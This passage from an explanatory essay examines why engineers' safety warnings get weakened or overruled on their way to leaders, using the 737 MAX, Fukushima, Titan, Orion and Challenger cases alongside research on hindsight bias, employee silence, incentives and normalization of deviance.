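Officials had some reason to hesitate. Other data suggested that the two crashes did not involve the same system, as Wallace reported in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*. Officials also said they had wanted more detailed data before deciding, and the inspector general's review found emails from those days that supported this, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash.

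The engineer's figure was plausible even without flight data. Two crashes in the plane's first 22 months of service suggest a chance of about 17% in any 60 days, before allowing for the growth of the fleet. The December projection implied less than 1%. The grounding removed the risk, so nobody can say which estimate was closer for the months that followed.

### Fukushima

At Fukushima, the technical staff's calculation did reach an executive. In 2002, a Japanese government panel of earthquake researchers warned that earthquakes along the trench off the country's northeast coast could cause large tsunamis. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008, a subsidiary of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters there. The main reactor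 buildings stood about 10 meters above sea level.

Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided in July 2008 to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the estimate. He did not order any protective measures in the meantime. A TEPCO engineer working on tsunamis later testified that he had expected the company to go ahead with them. In March 2011 a wave of about 15 meters flooded the plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors.

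Muto doubted the basis of the estimate he had, but did not offer a lower one. Asking for a study is a reasonable response to doubt. But the reactors kept running during the study, so TEPCO was accepting the risk in the meantime, however large it was.

Japanese courts have disagreed about that decision. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found that the government's assessment had considerable scientific reliability and called Muto's delay "unforgivable".

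Both of the main rulings in 2025 favored the executives:

- In March, the Supreme Court upheld the criminal acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, another executive, because a tsunami of that size had been unforeseeable, Newsday reported.
- In June, the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen award. It held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

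These rulings do not settle whether the risk was acceptable. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year. A court may reasonably decline to blame someone for not acting on such odds, especially when experts dispute them. But for a reactor, those odds are very poor. In the US assessments that Siu and colleagues reviewed, the estimated risk of core damage from all the causes covered was 1 in 10,000 per year or lower. Most earthquakes of the kind the panel described would not have sent a 15-meter wave to this plant. But if even one in 20 did, the risk from flooding alone would have equaled the highest of those US estimates.

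### The Titan submersible

Titan was a carbon-fiber submersible that OceanGate used to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. It imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave the company a written inspection report in January 2018. He objected that nobody had scanned the hull for hidden flaws, and that the maker of the viewing window had certified it only to about 1,300 meters, roughly a third of the depth of the Titanic wreck. OceanGate dismissed him within days. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and they later settled.

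Lochridge did not estimate the probability of an implosion. In 2024, after the submersible had been lost, he told a Coast Guard hearing that it had been "inevitable" that something would happen (Michigan Public, 2025). His 2018 report is better evidence because he wrote it without knowing the outcome.

In a 2019 interview with *Smithsonian* magazine, Rush called commercial submersibles "obscenely safe" because nobody had been injured in one for more than 35 years. He attributed this record to regulations that he thought had held back innovation. The record was the wrong reference class for Titan because it came from vessels built under rules that Titan did not follow. OceanGate had chosen not to have Titan independently certified.

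The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) attributes the Titan's implosion to OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. It also cites a toxic workplace culture and an ineffective federal process for handling whistleblowers. Deliso's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (2025) reports that investigators found OceanGate's CEO, Stockton Rush, had received repeated warnings.

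Former employees testified that OceanGate put profit ahead of safety. Money probably influenced Rush, but a leader can judge a physical risk very poorly even when he shares it. Rush piloted the dive that killed him, so he must have believed the risk was low or been willing to accept a high one.

### Why disaster reports can mislead

These histories may make dissenting staff look wiser than they are. Investigators study a project because it ended in disaster, then search its records for ignored warnings. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. In that many pages, investigators could probably find a concern about almost any part of an aircraft.

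The warnings also tend to match the disasters less closely than they seem to afterward. Pierson worried about rushed production, while the committee's account of the crashes centers on the design of MCAS. The 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one the 2002 panel had described. After the hull that Lochridge had criticized cracked, OceanGate scrapped it, and Titan was lost with a replacement. Lochridge was right about how the company inspected its work, but he could not have examined the hull that failed.

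Investigators rarely write official reports about warnings that no disaster followed. Suppose engineers give serious warnings on 1,000 projects, leaders overrule every one, and ten projects end in disaster. Investigators will write ten reports, each describing an overruled warning. Someone who reads all ten will think that overruling engineers leads to disaster, although 99% of the overruled projects ended safely.

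To learn whether warnings predict failure, a researcher would also need to know how often projects without a warning fail. If ten in 1,000 projects fail with or without a warning, the warnings don't help predict failure. If ten in 1,000 fail with a warning but only one in 10,000 without, a project with a warning is 100 times as likely to fail. Researchers cannot make this comparison from investigations of single disasters.

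Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the original decision, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using the case of a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Some participants had to decide in advance whether the city should take the precaution, and 24% said yes. Others received parallel evidence but learned that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. They also thought the flood had been more likely than the first group did. Instructions meant to counteract the bias had no significant effect.

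The Japanese courts faced a similar question, and the risk of hindsight bias is a good reason to discount the harshest language of the 2022 ruling. It is also a reason for caution about the House committee's description of officials who "gambled" with the public's safety, because the committee already knew the outcome.

Hindsight does not fully explain the gap, however. The simulator test, the 15.7-meter calculation and Lochridge's report all existed before the disasters. The FAA's December projection is especially hard to dismiss, because staff produced it using the agency's usual method for assessing risk after an accident, and investigators did not have to pick it out of a mass of complaints. Hindsight can still lead people to give such documents too much weight.

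A warning can also be correct even if nothing goes wrong. An engineer who puts the risk at 1% expects a safe outcome 99 times in 100. If a 1% risk is too high given the stakes, the engineer is right to oppose all 100 launches, even though about 99 of the objections will look mistaken afterward.

Auditors sometimes examine a dispute before anyone has died. In two incidents in 2023, bird strikes on 737 MAX planes triggered a device that protects the engine, and smoke entered the cabin in one and the cockpit in the other. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, one FAA team wanted to change takeoff procedures until the manufacturers had a permanent solution. A second team objected that the change could increase pilots' workload and create new dangers. Both teams were arguing for safety. If a plane later crashed, which team's advice looked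 like an ignored warning would depend on whether the cause was smoke or an overworked pilot.

### Surveys that did not start from a disaster

Better evidence comes from asking people at every rank the same questions before anyone knows what will go wrong, and the best of it is from hospitals. In *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals* (2008), Singer, Falwell and colleagues analyzed answers from 18,361 people at 92 hospitals. They counted how often each group gave answers that suggested a poor safety climate, meaning that they did not see their hospital as putting safety first or making it easy to raise problems.

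Frontline workers gave such answers 1.4 times as often as senior managers, a difference of 4.8 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 17% and 12%. Supervisors were in between, 3.1 points above senior managers. The gap between senior managers and frontline workers was wider among nurses and narrower among physicians. An earlier survey of 15 California hospitals, conducted by Singer and colleagues in 2001, also found frontline workers more critical than senior managers.

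The researchers did not choose these hospitals because of a disaster, so hindsight does not explain the difference. The difference is also modest, nowhere near NASA's factor of a thousand, and most people at every level gave answers that did not suggest a problem. People described how they viewed safety at their hospital but did not estimate the probability of harming a patient, so a nurse and a hospital president could disagree about whether it is easy to report mistakes while expecting the same number of deaths.

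The survey alone cannot show who was right. Frontline staff see more of the daily work and managers see more of the hospital, and each group may have reasons to slant its answers. In a follow-up, *Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (2009), Singer and colleagues compared the answers with rates of potentially avoidable complications at 91 hospitals. Patients were less likely to suffer these complications where frontline staff reported a better safety climate, but senior managers' views did not predict them.

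This is the best evidence here that frontline staff know something their leaders do not. It is not conclusive, because each hospital has few senior managers, so their average is noisy. Complications are also common enough to count, unlike spacecraft losses, so frontline staff could be good at judging everyday harm but no better than anyone else at judging rare catastrophes.

Evidence from other industries also suggests a gap, but it is less independent of disasters. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker surveyed workers at all five of BP's US refineries and received more than 7,000 responses. In its 2007 report, the panel described managers at some of the refineries as considerably more positive about safety than operators and maintenance workers. It reported results for each question but gave no single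 figure for the gap. The explosion prompted the survey and may have influenced the answers, although it happened at only one of the five refineries.

In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA reported a "disconnect" over safety culture between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company. The panel drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Congress had ordered the review because of the 737 MAX crashes, so Boeing was not chosen at random. The panel did not measure how large the disconnect was.

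Boeing also surveyed some of its staff in 2016, two years before the first crash, so hindsight could not have influenced their answers. Of the FAA-authorized employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. But Boeing did not compare these answers with executives' views, so they are evidence of pressure on technical staff but only weak evidence about a gap between ranks.

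### The Orion heat shield

In a recent case, NASA leaders rejected a warning about the Orion capsule's heat shield, and the crew came home safely. An uncrewed Orion's shield had lost chunks of charred material on the return from the Moon in 2022, during the Artemis I mission. NASA decided to fly four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II with its heat shield as already built, and to protect them by changing the capsule's flight path. Scientific American quoted a senior official telling reporters in September 2025 that "from a risk perspective, we feel very confident," a statement that included no probability.

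Charles Camarda, a former NASA astronaut, thought the decision was wrong. His *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* describes a meeting at NASA headquarters on January 8, 2026, that he had expected to be a technical discussion. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, opened it by declaring the decision final, and Camarda writes that he was not going to be allowed to present his position.

Other accounts are more favorable to NASA. According to a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman accepted the plan at a meeting of more than three hours, after reviewing the data and talking to the agency's engineers. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that two concerned former astronauts attended a meeting that January and appeared to accept the decision afterward, though Camarda's own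 account suggests that he, at least, did not.

NASA had also appointed an independent team to review the heat shield. *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision* quotes its leader as saying that two people strongly opposed flying the shield at first, but that the team's testing discussions with NASA's engineers persuaded them and its conclusions were unanimous. KQ2 reported that Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who served on the team, still called the shield "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts, but believed the agency understood the problem well enough to fly. Camarda no longer worked for NASA, so this was not a straightforward case of leaders overruling their own engineers.

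Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and its crew returned safely. The safe return is only weak evidence about which side had the better estimate of the risk. Suppose critics had put the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 20 and NASA had put it at 1 in 1,000. A safe return had a 95% chance if the critics were right and a 99.9% chance if NASA was. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give NASA's a 51% chance of being right.

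A disaster would have been 50 times as likely under the critics' estimate as under NASA's, so it should have left the same person 98% confident that the critics were right. A single loss can therefore reveal a lot about a spacecraft, even though a single safe flight reveals almost nothing. The recovered heat shield is much more useful evidence than the crew's survival, because engineers can compare the material it lost with NASA's prediction that the new flight path would keep the damage within safe limits.

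## Why do warnings weaken on the way up?

The chief engineer of Boeing's 737 MAX program told Congress that he had not known about the "catastrophic" simulator test. A warning can get lost like this without anyone trying to hide it. Several people may stand between the person who sees a fault and the person who decides what to do about it, and each has to choose whether to pass the warning on, how strongly to word it and how soon to send it.

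### How small losses add up

Warnings can weaken across several layers of management even when each manager passes on most of what they hear. Suppose four managers stand between an engineer and the chief executive, and each passes a warning on intact 70% of the time. The warning then reaches the chief executive intact only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). For it to arrive intact 90% of the time, each manager would have to pass on more than 97% of warnings intact. A second, independent route of the same kind would raise the chance from 24% to 42%, but it would add less if both routes ran through the same cautious vice president.

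In the other illustration, every manager passes the warning on but halves the stated risk. An engineer's 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 200, then 1 in 400, then 1 in 800, and reaches the chief executive as 1 in 1,600. Four halvings would not explain the thousandfold gap at NASA, which would take ten layers of halving, or four layers that each cut the risk by a factor of more than five. This fits the evidence that management did not derive its 1 in 100,000 from the engineers' number.

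Warnings can also arrive late. When a large project goes wrong, senior management often takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, to become fully aware of it, according to Keil, Smith and colleagues in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*

### Do executives know only 4% of problems?

Management writers often claim that executives know about 4% of an organization's problems, middle managers 9%, supervisors 74% and frontline workers 100%. They call this the "iceberg of ignorance" and credit Sidney Yoshida, a consultant. A Lean Journey, a manufacturing blog, traces it to a 1989 symposium in Mexico City. Leading for Change, in *Spotting the Iceberg of Ignorance*, connects it to Yoshida's work with a single Japanese company, Calsonic, and says it doesn't know whether the numbers are accurate.

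The figure doesn't seem to come from any published study. Advisorpedia's *Why Leaders Miss What Employees Know* still presents it as research, but the usual accounts give no method, sample or data. In the version quoted in Form Follows Function's *The Ignorance of Management*, the percentages also cover only "front line problems", which frontline workers could be expected to know about, and exclude problems visible mainly from the top, such as a shortage of cash. An executive who knew only 4% of frontline problems might still be well informed if those were the most serious ones.

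*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found about 15 earlier studies of people misreporting the status of software projects. One line of work used a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. It suggested that 60% of status reports on high-risk projects are biased, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. About 40% of reports would then be too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic, so an executive who treated every report as too optimistic would often be wrong. These figures come from the simulation, not from comparing real reports with the true state of each project.

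### Why people keep bad news to themselves

People are reluctant to deliver bad news even when they have little to fear. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser designed a 1970 experiment to isolate this reluctance from other reasons for withholding bad news, such as the messenger's relationship with the recipient or any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

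Researchers later tested the effect on strangers by "losing" postcards on public transportation in five European cities. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports that people who found the cards returned more with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important. This happened in every city except Madrid. The finders did not know the recipient, so they had little reason to fear punishment.

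*It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes another experiment, with 309 participants, that compared good and bad news delivered in person, by text message and by email. People were more reluctant to deliver bad news than good, and the channel did not affect their reluctance. This fits a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good. If that fear is the cause, giving staff an online form instead of a meeting won't remove the reluctance.

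Rank adds further reasons for silence. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees, whom they recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. The reasons they gave included these fears and beliefs, and most people gave more than one reason:

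| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would face retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

The interviewees were fairly young volunteers from industries such as finance and consulting, so the percentages may not hold for reactor operators or rocket engineers. The 85% figure counts everyone who had ever kept quiet about a concern, including anyone who raised 99 concerns and withheld one. The study therefore does not provide a realistic value for the 70% in the first illustration.

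Silence often spread from one employee to another. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A manager who hears nothing from a whole team may conclude that there is no problem, when the team's members have learned from each other not to mention it.

Some of what they learn becomes a set of unspoken rules. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined these in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation. Employees there held back even suggestions meant to help the company. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five beliefs that the research identified:

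- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go around the boss.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up hurts a person's career.

Only the last of these rules is plainly about punishment. People may follow the others out of good manners. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." Ben Powers, the Marshall engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, followed the third rule when he did not go over his superior's head.

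The rule about solid data is especially harmful when the danger is a rare catastrophe, because it holds people to the same impossible standard of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced.

### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

Some warnings reach the right person but don't change the decision. *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects* (Keil, 2019) describes a project, initially estimated at $29 million, to replace a database at California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Employees told the department's director, Frank Zolin, that they doubted the project would work, and the head of the data center called it "a turkey". Zolin continued anyway. He later explained that the department had already committed $35 million or $40 million, and that he had probably wasted another $6 million to $12 million trying to save that investment.

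Researchers call people's tendency to ignore bad news the deaf effect. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014), a laboratory experiment on troubled software projects, found that people were more likely to ignore bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job did not include reporting it. They saw such a warning as less relevant and the risk as lower.

Leaders can reasonably consider a messenger's credibility, since some people are right more often than others, but job descriptions are a worse guide to who is right. An engineer who notices a fault in a neighboring team's part has no formal duty to report on it, but may well be right. The experiment suggests that leaders will tend to discount this sort of warning, although laboratory decisions have none of the consequences of real ones.

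### Fear and futility need different remedies

An employee who expects to be ignored may therefore be right. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, ten people mentioned futility and nine mentioned retaliation. Both beliefs lead employees to stay silent, but a company that reduces one may not reduce the other.

Suppose an employee's warning has probability p of fixing a problem and probability q of getting the employee punished. Let b be the value the employee places on fixing the problem and c the harm the punishment would do to the employee. Speaking up is worthwhile if p × b is greater than q × c. A rule against retaliation lowers q but does not raise p. If p is close to zero, even an employee who faces no risk of punishment has little reason to spend an afternoon writing a memo.

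To reduce fear, an organization can protect people's identities and punish managers who retaliate. Milliken and colleagues suggest an ombudsman outside the normal hierarchy who keeps complaints confidential. To reduce futility, someone with the power to change the decision has to answer each warning, and staff need to see that some warnings lead to action. Three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, which NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes, traced silence partly to a feeling of powerlessness. They were a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. The feeling mattered much less when employees thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*

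Anonymity makes a warning safer to send, but it also keeps the recipient from judging the sender's credibility, and Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests that this makes the warning easier to ignore. A confidential channel is probably better in most cases, because an intermediary who knows the sender can vouch for their expertise without naming them.

### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

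A subordinate can also have a rational motive to change a warning instead of withholding it. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explained how this motive arises when a firm judges an employee's work subjectively because it has no objective measure of the result.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know something, such as the risk of a launch. An employee can work to estimate it, and the boss already has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This works well as long as the employee doesn't know that estimate, because both are trying to estimate the same thing and careful work will usually bring the employee's answer closer to the boss's.

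But employees usually have some idea of what the boss thinks. Call that idea b. The report most likely to match B is then a mixture of the employee's own estimate and the boss's apparent view:

Report = w × S + (1 − w) × b

The weight w is close to 1 when the employee can barely guess the boss's view. It falls to 0 when the employee knows that view exactly, because the employee then earns the most by repeating it, and the boss learns nothing.

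Shifting an estimate toward what the chief executive already believes can weaken a warning more than halving the risk at each layer. Suppose an engineer's estimate is 1 in 100, everyone knows that the chief executive believes 1 in 10,000, and each of four people, starting with the engineer, moves the number halfway toward that belief, counting in powers of ten. The engineer reports 1 in 1,000, the next person reports about 1 in 3,200, and the chief executive hears about 1 in 7,500. The chief executive would probably take this as independent support for the original belief, even though the adjustments produced most of the agreement.

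The model's assumptions fit estimates of rare catastrophes unusually well. Safe flights rarely show who was right about the risk, whereas a software project eventually works or fails. The boss therefore has little except their own opinion to judge the engineer by.

Bosses could counter this by keeping their estimates to themselves until staff have given theirs, but the Overcoming Bias post says that bosses of yes-men make their opinions clear. It suggests they do so because their own superiors would think less of them if their staff disagreed with them. That is plausible, but the post offers no data for it.

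Economists also disagree about whether the problem is unavoidable. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its employees stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that the right contract can produce both hard work and truthful reports. Even if they are right in theory, a company would still have to find that contract and use it.

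### Paying for early warnings

Incentive pay can discourage warnings even when the boss has no opinion for employees to echo. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) modeled an employee who privately learns how likely a project is to succeed and can warn a boss who may cancel it.

Some invented numbers show how their model works. Suppose careful work takes effort worth 10 to the employee and raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%. The boss must offer a success bonus of at least 50 (10 ÷ 0.2) to make it worthwhile. An employee who later sees that the project has only a 30% chance of success still expects to earn 15 (0.3 × 50) by keeping quiet. That employee has a reason to warn the boss only if the boss pays them at least 15 when the project is canceled. The best contract therefore pays more for an early warning than for a failure without one, but less than for success.

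The drawback of this reward is that a careless employee can collect it too. Once the boss cancels a project, nobody can learn whether it would have succeeded, so the boss loses some evidence about how hard the employee worked. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the boss should, if possible, promise in advance to continue some projects that are likely to lose money.

This result is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, though leaders could cite it as a good reason for not acting on every warning. The boss in the model bears the loss from continuing a bad project, but when a launch goes ahead despite a warning, the crew bears much of the loss. A salary that doesn't depend on the launch is probably safer for people whose job is to assess such risks, because they lose no pay by reporting bad news.

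### When checking makes reports worse

An organization that distrusts its status reports can send auditors to check them. Keil and colleagues studied how this worked in one US state, where an oversight board could cut off funding for large software projects. They carried out 118 interviews with 95 people, most of whom were involved in nine of these projects.

On some projects, the audits created a cycle of distrust. Project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and unhelpful, so they reported defensively. The auditors took this defensiveness as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the teams more defensive. The researchers chose the projects for variety and needed each agency's permission, so the study cannot show how common the cycle is. But the cycle is a reason to doubt that more inspection always produces more honest reports, particularly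 when the inspector can also end the project.

### What separates filtering from suppression

Leaders can fairly reply that managers are supposed to filter what they pass on. If each of 10,000 employees raised one concern a month, a chief executive would receive about 500 every working day, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 83 hours. Somebody has to decide which ones the chief executive sees, and a good filter makes a serious warning more likely to get attention.

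The state oversight board that Keil and colleagues studied filtered projects openly. It rated each project green if it was routine, yellow if the agency needed to pay attention, and red if the board did. Anyone could know in advance what each color meant, and even the projects that needed no attention had a rating on record. Someone who suppresses a warning usually follows no stated rule and leaves no record, so nobody higher up can tell that the warning existed.

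Managers can be open about how they filter warnings and still use the wrong rule. A manager who forwards only likely problems will pass on a 50% chance of a two-week delay and drop a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a crew. The rule has to account for how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Color-coded ratings can also hide the size of a risk, since 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000 may both be rated green. For possible catastrophes, the summary should include the original estimate, the name of anyone who changed it, and the reason for the change.

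A useful test of a manager's decision to leave something out is whether the manager's boss, on seeing the omitted information, would agree with the decision. Marshall's managers probably failed this test when they did not tell the head of the Shuttle program about the O-rings.

Leaders can run this test before an accident by reading a random sample of the concerns that managers have closed. If one in ten should have gone higher, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 100 should have, the chance is 18%. Sampling can therefore expose a manager who routinely buries warnings, but it will probably miss a single serious one. To catch that one, the person who raised the concern needs to know that it has been closed and needs a way to take it further.

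## Why do leaders draw more reassurance from the same evidence?

Some leaders hear a warning in full and still estimate a lower risk than the people who gave it. Before the Challenger accident, everyone at NASA knew that all 24 Shuttle flights had returned safely. That record justified only slight reassurance, and no more for managers than for engineers. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people take too much comfort from such a record. Much of their evidence applies to engineers as well as leaders, so it explains optimism shared by both groups better than it explains disagreement between them.

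### What 24 safe flights prove

The 24 safe flights were only about 1.27 times as likely under management's estimate of the risk per flight (1 in 100,000) as under the engineers' (1 in 100). Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, the flights multiply the odds in favor of management's figure by that ratio (0.99999²⁴ ÷ 0.99²⁴). Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should now give management's a 56% chance. Someone who began 90% sure of management's figure should end at 92%, and someone who began 10% sure should end at 12%. The last two would both have read the evidence correctly and would still disagree almost as much as before. NASA would have needed about 229 safe flights in a row to multiply the odds by ten, which would have taken roughly 50 years at the Shuttle's average pace.

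A loss is much stronger evidence than a success, because it is a thousand times as likely under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 as under management's 1 in 100,000. The 24 successful flights before Challenger's loss had favored management's figure by a factor of only 1.27, so all 25 flights together shifted the odds by about 790 to 1 toward the engineers' figure (1,000 ÷ 1.27). Even someone who started out 90% sure of management's figure should then have been about 99% sure of the engineers'.

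This calculation counts each flight only as safe or lost, but NASA also knew that seven of the 24 flights had come back with damage to the O-rings between booster segments. Suppose a Shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk would show such damage on 30% of its flights, and one with a 1 in 100,000 risk on 15%. Seven damaged flights and 17 undamaged ones would then favor the higher risk by about 4.7 to 1 (2⁷ × (0.70 ÷ 0.85)¹⁷), which more than cancels the factor of 1.27 favoring the lower risk. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on whether an organization counts a damaged flight as a success or as a warning.

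### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how NASA came to count such flights as successes. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when a group comes to accept as normal a fault that its own rules once treated as a warning. Vaughan found a repeated cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew. Each review started from the damage the last one had accepted, so the limit on acceptable damage kept rising, although nobody had decided to raise it very far.

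When an O-ring eroded by a third of its radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three, because a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep. But Thiokol had not designed the O-rings to erode at all. Feynman objected that a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the damage did not alarm people at the time. Some signals were mixed, since a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak because the circumstances, such as the unusual cold at the January 1985 launch, seemed too rare to happen again. Some damage happened so often that it seemed normal for the machine.

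Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules, but she told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". A waiver, for example, was a formal procedure for accepting a known problem. She writes in her book that "engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on. This contradicts the popular view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and Vaughan writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'" in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

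The early tests of the booster joints support Vaughan's account. In 1977, engineers filled a motor case with fluid at 50% above launch pressure, and the joints leaked. Thiokol's engineers argued that this showed the design was sound, because the leak came only in the last of 20 pressure cycles. Power to Explore reports that Marshall's managers thought the good results from full test firings of the motor far outweighed the bad results from the pressure tests. The development and qualification program included seven such firings, all without a leak, but seven clean firings show only that the failure rate is probably below about 35% per firing. NASA's investigators later found that the test joints also differed from those on a real flight, because engineers had crawled inside the motor before each firing to pack extra putty into gaps.

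Critics, including the sociologist Charles Perrow in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, reply that Vaughan understates the role of power. In Perrow's view, the managers overruled the engineers because they had the authority to do so, and attributing the decision to culture obscures this. Some engineers had also never accepted the damage, or had stopped accepting it. Ray and Miller at Marshall objected to the joint design for years. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in a memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

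Vaughan partly concedes this point in *System Effects*, which faults the Presidential Commission for not mentioning that managers' power over engineers stifled the engineers' input in crucial decisions. But her claim that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history is too strong, since several top officials told the Commission they had not known of the launch restriction on the boosters.

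The two explanations probably apply to different periods. Normalization explains why most engineers and managers kept flying with damaged seals from 1981 to 1985, when the two groups mostly agreed. It is much less convincing for the night before the launch, when the engineers who knew the seals best opposed launching and four vice presidents overruled them.

The board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia applied Vaughan's explanation to the foam that struck the Shuttle's wing. NASA had seen foam come off on many earlier flights and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. This second case fits the explanation but is not fully independent support, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff.

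### Near misses that look like successes

Vaughan's evidence comes from the history of one agency, but experiments can test whether people generally mistake good luck for safety. In the first of Dillon and Tinsley's studies, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on which version they read. They rated the manager who had a near miss about the same as the one who succeeded, and both quite differently from the one who failed. This helps explain why people who had heard about near misses chose riskier options in the later studies. They seem to have counted each near miss as a success.

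Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey found a similar pattern among pilots, in a study described in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019). They had 142 pilots read about flights that had taken off in doubtful weather. Some of the fictional pilots had no trouble, some flew into cloud but turned back, and some crashed. The participants judged the pilots who turned back much like those who had no trouble. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline captains might respond differently.

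*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), an experiment with real money, did not find this effect. Each of the 160 participants faced a wheel with 18 fields, one of which would cost them most of their money for the round, and could buy or sell insurance against it. When the wheel stopped next to the losing field, participants did not significantly change the price they privately put on insurance. When they traded with each other in a market, buyers became more cautious after a near loss and offered about 12% more.

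This is a useful challenge to Dillon and Tinsley, whose participants made hypothetical choices. But Heinrich and colleagues also let people see the whole wheel. The risk was always 1 in 18, and a near loss gave people no information about it. Shuttle managers had to infer the risk from what happened on each flight, which made it much easier to draw the wrong lesson.

Other results are also mixed. In *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* (2017), people felt luckier after nearly hitting a large penalty, and the effects of near misses depended on whether the wheel stopped just before or just after the key field. According to *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, some studies found that farmers became more cautious after a close call, while in others close calls made farming seem less dangerous.

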